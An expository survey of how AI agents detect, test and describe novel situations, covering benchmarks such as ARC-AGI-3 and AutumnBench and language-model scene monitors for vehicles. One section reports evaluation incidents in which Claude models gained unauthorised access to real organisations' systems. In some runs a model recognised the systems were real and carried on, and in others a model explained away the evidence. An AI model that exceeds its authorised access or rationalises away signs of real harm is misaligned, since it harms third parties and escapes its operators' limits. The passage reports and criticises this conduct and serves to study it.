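| Version of the task | Control, before switch | Control, after switch | EvoBelief, before switch | EvoBelief, after switch |
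|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only with the door shut and hands empty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 61.7% | 95.0% |
| Unlocked door needs a second, empty-handed action | 1.7% | 0.0% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Easier control task | 48.3% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 78.3% |

The two harder versions exaggerate how much EvoBelief helps with the switch itself. The control had already failed before the switch because it lacked the unusual rules for the box or the door. EvoBelief's success rate in the first version rose after the switch because it had spent many early episodes learning how to lift the box. The easier task measures the effect of the switch more clearly, and there EvoBelief's success rate fell by only five percentage points after the key changed. Wang and colleagues had also used the random seeds for the two harder versions during development. On three new seeds, EvoBelief succeeded in 69.6% of episodes and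 the control in 1.3%.

This switch suits an agent that makes small revisions, because only the rule about the key needed replacing. However, EvoBelief can't use a new rule as established knowledge until independent evidence has accumulated, while Coltrane can include an uncertain hypothesis in its plans from the start and give it less weight. A Monopoly player who has just seen a rent rise tenfold could lose the current game while waiting for confirmation in a later one. But with a chemical that may decompose when heated, running a second test does less harm than relying on a coincidence.

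## Acting to find out what has changed

Coltrane had to wait for players to land on the right squares before it could learn how far a price rise extended. An agent that can choose its own observations may find out sooner, and it can get evidence it would never get by waiting. In the frictionless CartPole example, ordinary play can't distinguish the weak push from the doubled masses, but an agent that could load a known weight onto the cart could tell them apart. A passive classifier can't run such tests, because it has to decide from whatever pictures it receives.

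### Choosing a test

Suppose a robot's key no longer opens a door, and the robot thinks it equally likely that someone has changed all the locks or that this door is jammed. It can find out which by trying the key on another door that worked yesterday, since the key will work there only if the locks haven't changed. Retrying the same door wouldn't help, because the key will fail again in either case.

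Expected information gain puts a number on this difference. The robot's uncertainty about its hypotheses $h$ is their entropy, $H = -\sum_h P(h) \log_2 P(h)$, measured in bits. The expected information gain of a test $a$ is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the test:

$$\text{EIG}(a) = H - \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, H_{o,a}$$

Here $o$ is a possible outcome and $H_{o,a}$ is the entropy that remains after it. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of one bit. Trying the other door removes all of it whatever happens, for a gain of one bit, while retrying the same door removes none.

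Most real tests fall in between. If a jammed door gives way on one attempt in five, retrying it gains about 0.11 bits of information, because the door will probably stay shut, which only slightly favours the explanation that the locks were changed.

The calculation covers only the hypotheses the robot already has. A bent key would also fail on the second door, and a robot that hadn't considered this possibility would become certain that someone had changed the locks. If the robot includes the bent key as a third, equally likely hypothesis, trying the other door provides 0.92 of the 1.58 bits it needs. If the key failed there too, the robot would still have to examine it to find out whether it was bent.

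The same arithmetic would help a Monopoly agent that could look up prices. In the example where Boardwalk's price doubles, the agent has eight equally likely hypotheses, or three bits of uncertainty. Checking Pacific Avenue's price first would remove one bit, because half the hypotheses predict that it has doubled. Checking Park Place's price first would remove only 0.81 bits on average, because six of the eight hypotheses predict that it has doubled.

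### Testing guesses about a new object

*A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent for the pogo-stick task in Minecraft. After every action, the agent surveys the scene and compares what it finds with what it predicted. It describes a novelty by inferring what it can from the observation and its existing knowledge. For example, it infers that a new axe is a material object because the axe has a location, and only material objects can have a location in this world. It also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that it can break the axe or pick it up. It can store such guesses in a temporary part of its knowledge base and keep them for later tasks only after confirming them.

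In this framework, the agent starts exploring when it can't find a plan and knows too little about some object. It can then make learning about that object a goal in its own right.

In one of the developers' tests, a fence of unfamiliar material appeared around the crafting table just after the agent had collected its last ingredient. The agent had no information that the fence was unbreakable, so it planned to break through, did so, and built the pogo stick. This took 90.4 steps on average, compared with 87.7 when there was no fence. Breaking the fence was part of the plan, but it also tested the agent's guess that the fence could be broken. If the fence had held, the agent would have recorded that as another novelty. A test like this takes almost no extra work when the agent needs to take the step anyway.

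An outside team then tested the agent on 180 unfamiliar scenarios. Each trial repeated the task 1,000 times and introduced the novelty partway through. The agent raised no false alarms and detected 84.5% of the novelties. It did worse on changed attributes than on new kinds of object, because it had no expectations about things like the material of the arena's walls. Its completion rate after the novelty was between 76% and 91%, depending on the type and difficulty. The paper also gives an overall rate of 56%, which can't be an average of those figures.

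These results cover only inference, because the tested agent did not explore what new objects could do. It never picked up a new tool that was off its usual route. While the old trees were still there, it would not have discovered that a new type of tree gave extra wood.

Muhammad and colleagues propose two remedies but evaluate neither. An agent that finds a new axe could set itself goals such as breaking a tree with the axe in hand, then correct its model if the result is unexpected. An agent with several hypotheses could temporarily adopt one and pursue a goal that it expects to achieve only if that hypothesis is true. The neurosymbolic agent of Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues does run tests of this general kind after an action fails.

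Experiments interrupt the main task and can make it fail if time is short. Muhammad and colleagues argue that the experiments are worthwhile when the task recurs. If the experiments with the axe took 300 steps and the axe then saved 5 steps per run, the agent would have made up for those 300 steps after 60 runs, well within the outside team's 1,000 runs.

### Exploring after a failed action

*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) presents an agent that explores only when its plan fails. If an action doesn't have its expected effects, and the agent has no routine for that failure, it uses reinforcement learning to find a way around it. On each attempt, the agent follows the original plan up to the failed action and experiments from there. An attempt succeeds if the agent produces the effects that the failed action should have had, or those of a suitable later step, and can still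 plan a route to the final goal.

The agent receives 1,000 points for success and loses 1 point for each ordinary step. If it produces the right effects but can no longer reach the final goal, perhaps because it has used up its materials, the attempt ends with a penalty of 350 points.

The system assumes that whatever is new caused the failure. It therefore starts some attempts by walking to a randomly chosen new object, and it favours new actions and the action that failed. In one version, each favoured action $a$ gets a bonus when the agent is exploring:

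$$c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_t(a)}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N_t(a)$ is how many times the agent has tried action $a$, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus shrinks each time the agent tries the action, which steers it towards favoured actions it has tried less. The system subtracts the same quantity for all other actions, so it discourages an ordinary action most when the agent has hardly tried it. This could slow learning if the solution depends on such an action.

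The researchers tested RAPid-Learn on a 12-by-12 grid version of the pogo-stick task. The table gives the average number of steps to adapt and the success rate afterwards. "Guided" is the version with the bonus. The last column shows the faster of two baselines that had learned the whole task before the novelty and kept training after it.

| Novelty | Guided | Unguided | Transfer learning |
|---|---|---|---|
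| Rubber requires placing a tap in front of a new kind of tree | 28,500 steps, 95% | 37,300 steps, 91% | Never converged |
| Trees break only with an axe, which the agent must find | 2,350 steps, 95% | 1,490 steps, 84% | 98,000 steps, 90% |
| The crafting table is on fire, and the agent must find water | 8,610 steps, 98% | 5,120 steps, 98% | 167,000 steps, 90% |
| Axe and fire together, with axe and water already in hand | 4,020 steps, 97% | 6,930 steps, 98% | 176,000 steps, 93% |
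| Trees give planks when scraped but no longer give logs | 6,820 steps, 86% | 1,720 steps, 96% | 68,600 steps, 93% |

Most of the speedup seems to come from relearning only the step that failed, since the unguided version was also far faster than the baselines. Guidance reduced the average in two cases and increased it in three. These differences are uncertain because each case had ten trials and the results varied widely between trials.

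Outside a simulator, a robot that took one action every two seconds would still need nearly 16 hours for 28,500 steps. An agent that already suspected trees now require an axe could check this in a single attempt, but RAPid-Learn is meant for cases where the agent has no such hypothesis. In the tap example, the agent had to stand one block away from a tree, which its planning language couldn't express.

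RAPid-Learn learns a routine that works but does not produce a description of what changed. Goel and colleagues were working on ways to convert these routines into symbolic actions, a conversion they call non-trivial for neural networks. The system also ignores any novelty that does not break its plan, even a helpful one.

### Tests that cannot be undone

Expected information gain doesn't include the cost of a test. The robot with the useless key could also push hard against the door. A jammed door would open and a locked one would hold, so pushing would gain one bit, the same as trying the key elsewhere. But suppose pushing breaks the frame one time in ten, and repairing it costs as much as 200 minutes of the robot's work. On average, a push then costs as much as 20 minutes of work. If knowing the cause would save the robot only 10 minutes, it shouldn't push.

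A better rule is to score each test by the regret its result would remove from later decisions, minus the expected loss from running the test. This also excludes harmless tests that don't matter to the task, such as finding out why the arena walls are a different colour.

The agent has to predict the damage a test could do using a model it has already found to be wrong. RAPid-Learn's penalty for dead ends doesn't solve this problem, because the agent learns that a path leads to a dead end by getting stuck there. In a simulator it can then start again, but Langley's underwater vehicle would have no second attempt if it tested its propellers on the kelp and they failed to cut through.

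An agent in that position can start with tests it can reverse. The vehicle could compare sonar readings from two positions, then touch the edge of the kelp at low speed with open water behind it. Each test may provide less information, but the vehicle can still run another afterwards. Extreme caution also has a drawback, because an agent that never tests its model may keep using the wrong one. Losing one pogo stick in 1,000 runs is acceptable if it improves the other runs, but the vehicle has only one set of propellers.

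### Asking a person

An agent can also test a situation by asking a question, which usually leaves the world unchanged. Muhammad and colleagues mention communicating with people or other agents as a way to learn what a new object can do, but they don't develop the idea. The reasoning about locks and doors suggests that an agent should ask a question when the answer could change its next action and when asking has fewer drawbacks than finding out for itself, counting the interruption to the other person.

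The question "Has someone changed the locks?" separates the robot's two hypotheses. The answer gives the robot one bit of information if the person is always right, but only 0.53 bits if the person is right 90% of the time. An open question, such as "Do you know why my key doesn't work?", is harder to score because the robot can't list the possible answers, but it can reveal an explanation the robot hadn't considered, such as a bent key. The text interface of Liu and colleagues uses both kinds of question, depending on how confident it is in its partial interpretation.

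The robot then has to turn the answer "The locks are new" into something it can use, such as an edit to its domain model so that opening any door now requires a different key. If the person is 90% reliable, the robot should raise its confidence in this hypothesis from 50% to 90% and remain open to revising it as more evidence arrives. It could use Muhammad and colleagues' temporary knowledge to plan on the assumption that the locks are new, and store that as a lasting fact only after the key has failed on another door.

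### Learning games without instructions

General-purpose language models can now work out the rules of some games that nobody has explained to them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a benchmark of 135 such games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo a move. The player gets no instructions and has to infer the goal as well as the rules. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. Each game opens with an easy level, and later levels combine the rules the player has learned.

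Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed it without having seen it before. By this standard, the foundation says that people can solve all of the games, but that doesn't mean a typical person would. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

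For each level, the human baseline $h$ is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it. An agent that finishes in $a$ actions scores $(h/a)^2$, with a capped bonus for beating the baseline. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. The foundation stops a model once it has taken five times as many, when finishing the level would score only 4%. Later levels carry more weight. Exploratory moves count as actions but thinking between moves does not, so an agent can score higher by choosing informative tests.

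This replaced a more forgiving system. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that a preview competition ranked agents by levels completed, used the number of actions only to break ties, and allowed up to 96,000 steps per game. The winning entry, which scored 12.58%, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture and relied on broad search to find a winning sequence.

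Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and determines what it can remember.

| Model and date | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Official | Semi-private | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Official | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Keeps reasoning, summarises old moves | Public | 38.3% |
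| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard, keeps the model's own notes | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Provider Adapter, keeps hidden reasoning | Semi-private | 99.9% |

OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. The model had access to its recent moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar effect from independent tests. Astra scored 96.7% when its private reasoning was preserved, even on the setting with no reasoning effort, which was well above its best result on the Standard harness.

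Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%. A harness can also contain the solution. With a harness that researchers had built around a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% in one game but stayed at 0% in another.

Astra also explored efficiently. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The foundation had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even once they could win.

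### What a win says about the description

A high score shows that the agent learned enough about a game to win without many wasted moves, but not that it could state the rules, because nobody grades its description. The agent may be wrong about a rule that never affected its play.

The Standard harness comes closest to testing Astra's descriptions, since Astra could carry forward only what it had written down. ARC Prize found that the notes recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand Astra had invented, such as "retract10 to2". In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote programs to model individual games, including one for a maze with guards that compared its predictions with what happened. These notes and programs resemble the domain models that planners use. The lower score on the Standard harness suggests that the notes left out something useful,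 though the two harnesses also manage long histories differently.

ARC-AGI-3 also tests something slightly different from characterising a change. Its games are unfamiliar from the start and their mechanics are deterministic, so the player builds a model without first having to discover that a model it relied on no longer works. ARC Prize itself cautions that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

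AutumnBench, the set of grid worlds in which Warrier and colleagues compared people with language models, tests the player's learned model of the world more directly. The player first explores a world with no goal or reward, and can reset it at any time. The test then uses a modified version of the world or a new objective. Besides the tasks with hidden pictures and changed rules, AutumnBench includes a planning task in which the player must reach a target arrangement.

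People seem to have been running experiments as they explored. Resets and waiting to see what would happen each made up about 12.5% of their distinct actions. Together, these made up less than 7% for every model in the main comparison. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset the world in 31 of the 43 environments. People also tended to repeat similar moves before and after a reset, which is a sensible way to check whether the same action has the same effect. Warrier and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that resets caused the higher scores.

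People also triggered more of each world's rules while exploring, averaging 92.5% compared with 69% to 83% for the models. For four of the five models, triggering more rules was associated with significantly higher scores. But o3 had the best overall score of the five even though Claude 4 Sonnet triggered more rules, so triggering a rule didn't guarantee that a model would make use of it.

Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested later, scored 39.9% overall, against 27.5% for o3 and 90.2% for people. The model did best at planning (55.8%) and worst at detecting changes (19.8%). ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen a lot since its release, so these figures may be a poor guide to how newer models perform.

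Even here, a score is imperfect evidence about the model an agent has learned. An agent that acted at random reached the planning goals with an average probability of 0.40 within 1,000 steps, so some successes require no understanding. A low score can also reflect poor use of a correct model. A program with access to the true rules of every world still did worse than people on all three tasks. It had to cope with chance events, and its search for plans was limited.

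Players in the change-detection task don't have to identify which rule changed, so they could get full marks just by noticing when something first looked wrong. Warrier and colleagues scored only behaviour because they wanted to compare people with any kind of agent and thought answers in ordinary language would be impractical to grade automatically.

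## Describing unfamiliar situations in words

An agent that describes a novelty in ordinary language can combine familiar words into a new description, such as "a truck carrying traffic lights", instead of choosing from a list of categories or permitted edits. Trucks like this have caused Tesla's Autopilot to disengage because the cars detected the lights but didn't take into account that they were cargo.

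*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) defines a semantic anomaly as an unusual combination of individually familiar things, such as a truck carrying traffic lights. An open-set classifier has no unknown object to reject in that scene, because trucks and traffic lights are both known classes.

### From a scene to a judgement

Elhafsi and colleagues built a monitor for a simulated car that turns each scene into text and asks a language model about it:

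1. An object detector compares the camera image with a list of phrases and reports those that match, such as "a car on the road".
2. A program inserts these phrases into a prompt that explains the monitor's job and gives a worked example.
3. For each object, the language model answers four questions: whether it is common to see while driving, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre.
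4. The model labels each object, and then the whole scene, as normal or anomalous.

The questions relate the description to the task. In the worked example, a pedestrian carries a bright green balloon, which is harmless in itself, but the car might mistake it for a green light. The first step is less open-ended than the rest, because the designers wrote the list of phrases by combining objects with places. The monitor issues a warning but doesn't propose a response.

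The monitor checked the scene twice a second. It caught 46 of 50 anomalies (92%), including stop signs on billboards and an elephant in the next lane, but it flagged 22% of ordinary observations, or about one false alarm every 2.3 seconds. The scoring was generous, since one flag while an anomaly was in view counted as a detection. But a conventional detector with a similar false alarm rate (21%) caught only 48% of the anomalies under the same scoring, so frequent flagging doesn't explain the result.

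Most of the errors came from the object detector. When the researchers gave the language model true descriptions of the scenes, it caught all 50 anomalies and flagged only 8% of ordinary observations.

The language model could not make up for a bad description. In a separate test, it flagged only 9% of the object detector's mistakes and wrongly flagged 42% of its correct detections. A conventional method that estimates the vision model's uncertainty caught 80% of the mistakes with a similar rate of false alarms. An agent therefore needs one monitor for the meaning of the scene and another for the reliability of its vision.

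### Acting before the description is ready

A moving robot may not have time to wait for a language model to reason. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds to reason step by step about a drone's surroundings. At 2.5 metres per second, the drone's average speed in one of their simulations, it would fly about 47 metres in that time.

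The AESOP system splits the work between a fast detector and a language model. The detector converts each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with embeddings from normal operation. If it finds nothing similar, it raises an alarm, and the language model starts reasoning about whether the anomaly is dangerous. The model then either lets the drone carry on or chooses one of several prepared fallbacks, such as landing in a field. While the model reasons, the drone keeps every fallback within reach, usually by slowing down.

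In a test with a real drone, a keyboard on the ground triggered the alarm, but the language model correctly decided that the drone could still land. When another drone was already on the landing spot, the model sent the arriving drone elsewhere.

In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP's drone always reached the fallback that the language model had chosen. A planner that ignored the model's delay did so 23% of the time, and one that made a recovery plan only after detecting danger did so 15% of the time. The results show that the drone could wait safely for the model's answer, but they don't show whether the model chose well. The simulation also allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo took an average of 3.1 seconds in the timing tests.

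Sinha and colleagues tested the model's judgement separately, on written scenes for an air taxi. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. When it had to answer immediately, those rates fell to 65% and 6%, so answering faster would have meant missing more dangers.

Another way to save time is to reason before anything goes wrong. FORTRESS, which Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) present in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, uses a language or vision-language model to list what could go wrong in the robot's surroundings, in short phrases such as "high temperature" or "worker injury". When an alarm sounds, the robot compares descriptions of nearby objects with these phrases. It avoids anything whose description is closer in meaning to one of them than descriptions of safe scenes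 usually are. In a room under construction, it treated a ladder as safe but matched a person on a ladder to "worker injury".

With the best embedding model, FORTRESS averaged 90% accuracy across safe and unsafe descriptions from this room, slightly better than the 87% for o3-mini, a reasoning model that classified each description on the spot. But accuracy depended heavily on the embedding model. The one that did best in the room scored only 72% on written scenes for boats, while another scored 97%. A designer would need examples of dangerous scenes to choose between them, and such examples are scarce for dangers nobody has encountered.

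FORTRESS also returns to a fixed list of categories, though a model writes the list for each environment. The system treats a hazard as safe if it resembles nothing on the list. Longer lists generally improved accuracy. The robot can also report which hazards ruled out a fallback, which gives its operator a partial explanation.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) applies the two-stage approach to a small autonomous boat. After an alarm, a vision-language model receives a camera image with numbered routes drawn on it. It describes the hazard, explains why it matters, and either chooses a route or keeps the boat in place until a human operator takes over. Christensen and colleagues cite evidence that taking over can require more than 20 seconds, so a description that takes six seconds can still be useful.

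| System | Before the alarm | After the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AESOP (drone) | About 0.05 s to check each observation | 3.1 s for GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason, 18.9 s for GPT-4 |
| FORTRESS (drone) | 4 to 16 s to list possible failures | 0.01 s to check a description, 1.3 s to plan a route |
| Boat | Fast check adapted from AESOP | 5.7 s for GPT-4.1 to describe and choose, 59 s for GPT-5 at high effort |

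On the boat, GPT-5's extra time made little difference to the quality of its descriptions. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1's descriptions of 40 harbour scenes scored 0.83 and GPT-5's scored 0.87, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5, set to low effort, also graded all the descriptions by comparing them with short answers that people had written. It wasn't told which company's model had produced each one, but it may still have favoured descriptions in its own style.

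Choosing a route was harder than describing the hazard. A model can correctly identify that the boat should keep clear of a fire but fail to identify which of the numbered routes does that. The best model chose a route that human raters found acceptable in 68% of scenes. Always staying put would have been acceptable in 45%, and always taking the rightmost route in 50%. With only 40 scenes, the uncertainty ranges for these figures overlap.

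### Putting the difference between two sets into words

Some novelties are visible only across many observations. If a car's cameras have produced strange images all week, describing one image may miss what they have in common, but comparing the week's images with those from an ordinary week could reveal it.

VisDiff, from Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, makes such comparisons by proposing statements and then testing them. It takes 20 images from each set and writes a caption for every image, and GPT-4 suggests differences between the two groups of captions. VisDiff then checks each suggestion against all the images in both sets. In its simplest form, the score for a statement $y$ is

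$$s_y = \mathbb{E}_{x \in A}[v(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in B}[v(x,y)],$$

where $v(x,y)$ is 1 if the statement is true of image $x$ and 0 if it isn't. If 70% of this week's images show fog and 10% of the ordinary ones do, "fog" scores 0.6. "A street" scores zero if it is true of every image in both sets. The final version of VisDiff uses CLIP to measure how well each image matches the statement, because a graded match separated the sets better than a yes or no.

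Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of image sets with known differences, giving half credit for partly correct answers. On the 50 hardest pairs, one of which contrasted people practising yoga in the mountains with people meditating there, VisDiff's first answer scored 61% and the best of its first five scored 80%. On the 50 easiest pairs, the figures were 88% and 99%.

The method was designed for researchers who need to examine large datasets, but an agent could also use it to name the clusters that category discovery leaves unnamed. For example, comparing one of Jafarzadeh and colleagues' clusters with the rest of the images might produce the phrase "tree trunks".

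A difference between the new images and the old ones can be real without explaining the car's errors. If the errors began in November, "fog" and "people in coats" might both separate the new images from the old. To find out which is causing the errors, the agent would need images of fog without coats and coats without fog.

Later papers keep the two steps but carry them out differently. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) first builds a graph that describes each whole set, then looks for differences between the graphs. It produced better descriptions than the original VisDiff setup in five of six comparisons. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) applies the approach to driving data, using models that anyone can download and run. It still samples 20 images from each set at a time, because vision-language models cannot yet compare large datasets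 directly.

The test in the second step has to be strict, because a language model can always suggest more differences. If an agent tests 30 false statements at the usual 5% level, it should expect one or two to pass by chance. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has a language model check every document in two sets for a proposed property, and accepts the difference if it exceeds one percentage point. That threshold is low for small sets. If half of all documents have a property, two random samples of 1,000 will differ by more than one percentage point in the proposed direction about a third of the time.

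*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses a better safeguard. It compares the answers of two language models, for instance before and after a change to one of them. It uses one part of the data only to propose a statement of how the answers differ, then runs a blind test on the rest to check whether the statement distinguishes the two models' answers. A statement that only fits quirks of the first 20 examples should fail this test.

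### Fluent descriptions without support

A description can wrongly include something that isn't there. In driving tests by Elhafsi and colleagues, the object detector sometimes described an ordinary stop sign as "an image of a stop sign on a billboard" when there was no billboard. The researchers suspect the background lighting made the scene look flat. A car that relied on this description might drive past a real stop sign.

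Models can also give something unfamiliar a familiar but wrong label. In the harbour scenes, they often mistook a diver's warning flag or a distant person in the water for a buoy or clutter. Across all models, 64% of descriptions of diver flags were in the lowest-scoring quarter, compared with 30% for people in the water and 1% for fires. Fire is large and its meaning is obvious, whereas the flag is small and matters only because of divers the camera can't see.

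The weakest descriptions often sounded reasonable. In the lowest-scoring quarter, models averaged 0.16 out of 1 for recognising the hazard but 0.33 for the action they proposed. Advice such as "slow down" or "keep clear" suits almost any situation at sea, so it can score points even when the model has missed the hazard. Such advice may lead an operator to assume that the model has recognised the hazard. The description should therefore identify the object and its position, which the operator can check against the camera picture.

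Even an accurate phrase can lead a language model to the wrong conclusion. Elhafsi and colleagues' model flagged "a house on the sidewalk" because it treated the house as blocking the way, but the house stood beside the pavement. In another test, a robot had to put blocks into an orange bowl, and the model identified no risk of confusing the bowl with a light brown hat. Its explanation was that light brown and orange are different colours, but the two looked similar in the image.

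The model's reasoning was also fragile. It judged one stop sign on a billboard to be normal because "the vehicle should be able to recognize and obey stop signs". Listing the objects in a different order reversed both this verdict and a false alarm about a building. The model's explanations often closely followed the worked examples in the prompt. These results come from a 2023 model, and newer ones may be less sensitive, but rearranging the list is still a quick way to check whether the order affects the verdict.

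Vision-language models can avoid some of these problems by reasoning from the image itself. *CaptionQA* (2025) measures how much accuracy they lose when they have to rely on a description instead. GPT-5 answered nearly 98% of questions correctly when it could see the image, but did roughly 9% worse with only its own caption. The loss varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a much weaker model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, were 1.1% apart with the image and 17.2% apart with captions. An agent that stores descriptions and discards the images may therefore lose details it later needs.

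A model can give a wrong answer because it failed to see something or because it failed to understand what it saw. *SENSE-VAD* (2026) tries to separate these failures in driving scenes where the danger comes from how people behave. The model must list the important objects, predict what each person or vehicle will do, choose an action for the car, and report anything dangerous. If it lists a pedestrian but doesn't report the danger involving them, the failure is in understanding the scene rather than in seeing the pedestrian.

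### Testing what a description predicts

One way to check a description is to make a prediction from it and compare the prediction with what happens. In the test with blocks and bowls, Elhafsi and colleagues sometimes added an object that resembled a block or a bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head. The language model flagged 86% of these lookalikes as likely to confuse the robot, but only 16% of other objects. These results agreed well with people's judgement.

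The model did not successfully predict when the robot would fail. In trials with a lookalike, the robot failed 113 of the 216 times that the model had predicted trouble (52%) and 23 of the 34 times that it had not (68%). The difference could be chance, but it is the opposite of what accurate predictions would produce. The robot often reached for empty parts of the table, and it failed about 30% of the time even with nothing added. The model's descriptions covered what ought to confuse a robot in general and were not based on how this particular robot worked.

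In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) make prediction part of the monitor. A vision-language model receives a driving clip with the outcome hidden and states what the car should do, and the monitor compares this with what the car did. Because the model answers without seeing the outcome, it can't adjust its account of the scene to fit.

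On 235 computer-generated clips, this method judged 83.0% correctly, compared with 74.5% for a model that judged the video in a single step. It caught 77.3% of inappropriate actions, up from 53.6%, but wrongly flagged 12.0% of appropriate ones, up from 7.2%. These percentages work out to 26 more inappropriate actions caught and 6 more false alarms. The method can still fail if the model misreads the scene and the car makes the same mistake, because its prediction will then match the car's action.

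*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a related check, in which a vision-language model turns the latest video frames into a structured description of the scene and the system compares it with rules such as "no unexpected objects on the road" and "the traffic lights are consistent with the junction". A traffic light carried on a truck could break the second rule, but the system can only check for this if someone has thought of the rule in advance.

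### An agent's account of its own situation

Agents also have to describe their own situation, including whether they are doing what they were asked to do. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) studied robots that carry out a sensible task other than the one in their instructions. For example, a robot told to put away a cup might put away a plate. An observer can spot the mistake only by comparing the scene with the instruction. Vision-language models are still weak at recognising such failures, but a model that Grislain and colleagues trained on examples of them did better than larger general models.

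An agent may also have false information about where it is. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes tests in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic reports that the models treated the live systems as part of the exercise through most of each run. The three models responded differently once there were signs that the systems were real:

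- **Claude Opus 4.7** eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but continued anyway. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- **Claude Mythos 5** considered early on that it might be on the real internet, where its plan would be "NOT okay". It then talked itself back into believing that it was in a simulation and never reconsidered.
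- **An internal research model** concluded late in its run that its target was real because it had no connection to the exercise, and stopped.

Only Mythos 5 kept a mistaken description until the end. Opus 4.7 described the situation correctly but did not act on that description. Anthropic's later summary attributes every such case to the model's belief that the real system was part of the challenge, but its detailed account mentions that reasoning for only two of the four runs.

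Mythos 5 had only weak evidence that its environment was staged. It didn't recognise the certificate authorities behind its secure connections, and it took a system date in 2026 as proof of staging. But a model whose training data end before 2026 should expect unfamiliar names and later dates in the real world too. When outside systems later reacted to its actions, it took them for scripted parts of the test. An agent that can explain away every observation like this can't discover that it is wrong.

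The prompt was a reason to believe in the simulation, but not a conclusive one. Suppose a model starts 99% confident in what it has been told. An observation that is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation should lower its confidence to about 91%, and a second, independent observation of equal strength should lower it to about 50%. A mistake could harm people outside the test, so the model should stop and ask well before its confidence falls that far.

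Anthropic infers what the models believed from their written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what drove their actions. The company has an interest in presenting the incidents as a failure of the test setup more than of the models. It cautioned that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison, and said it was in talks with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, about an outside review.

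## Scoring a description and testing whether it helps

A correct description does not guarantee a good response. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems it had entered were real, but carried on. An agent can also respond well despite a wrong description. Evaluators can score a description by its agreement with an answer key, by the error in a parameter the agent estimates, by how well the agent's revised model predicts, or by how much the description helps whoever has to respond, and the same description can pass some of these tests and fail others.

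### Four tests that can disagree

A simplified version of the fighter-jet mission that Chadwick and colleagues describe has a single missile launcher. The launcher's range has grown from 40 km to 60 km, but the jet's AI has detected only that missiles now reach the jet farther out than before. The table shows scores for four descriptions the AI might give.

| Description | Type of novelty | Error in range | Predictions on the usual approach | Result of planning with it |
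|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the agents has changed | Correct | No estimate | None | The jet can't plan a new route and has to abort |
| The launcher's range is 58 km | Correct | 2 km | Wrong between 58 and 60 km | A missile can hit the jet at 59 km |
| The launcher's range is 70 km | Correct | 10 km | Wrong between 60 and 70 km | The jet is safe but takes a longer detour |
| A hidden second launcher stands 20 km closer | Correct | 20 km, since the range stays at 40 km | All correct | A missile can hit the jet if it approaches from the other side |

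The descriptions here are scored against the SAIL-ON hierarchy. A longer missile range and an additional launcher both count as agent novelties in that hierarchy, so all four descriptions get full marks, even though the last one gives the wrong cause.

The error in the range does separate the descriptions, but it ranks 58 km as better than 70 km, even though a pilot would be safer assuming 70. An evaluator could penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, but would need to know what the number is for. If it were the range of the jet's own missiles, an overestimate would be the dangerous error.

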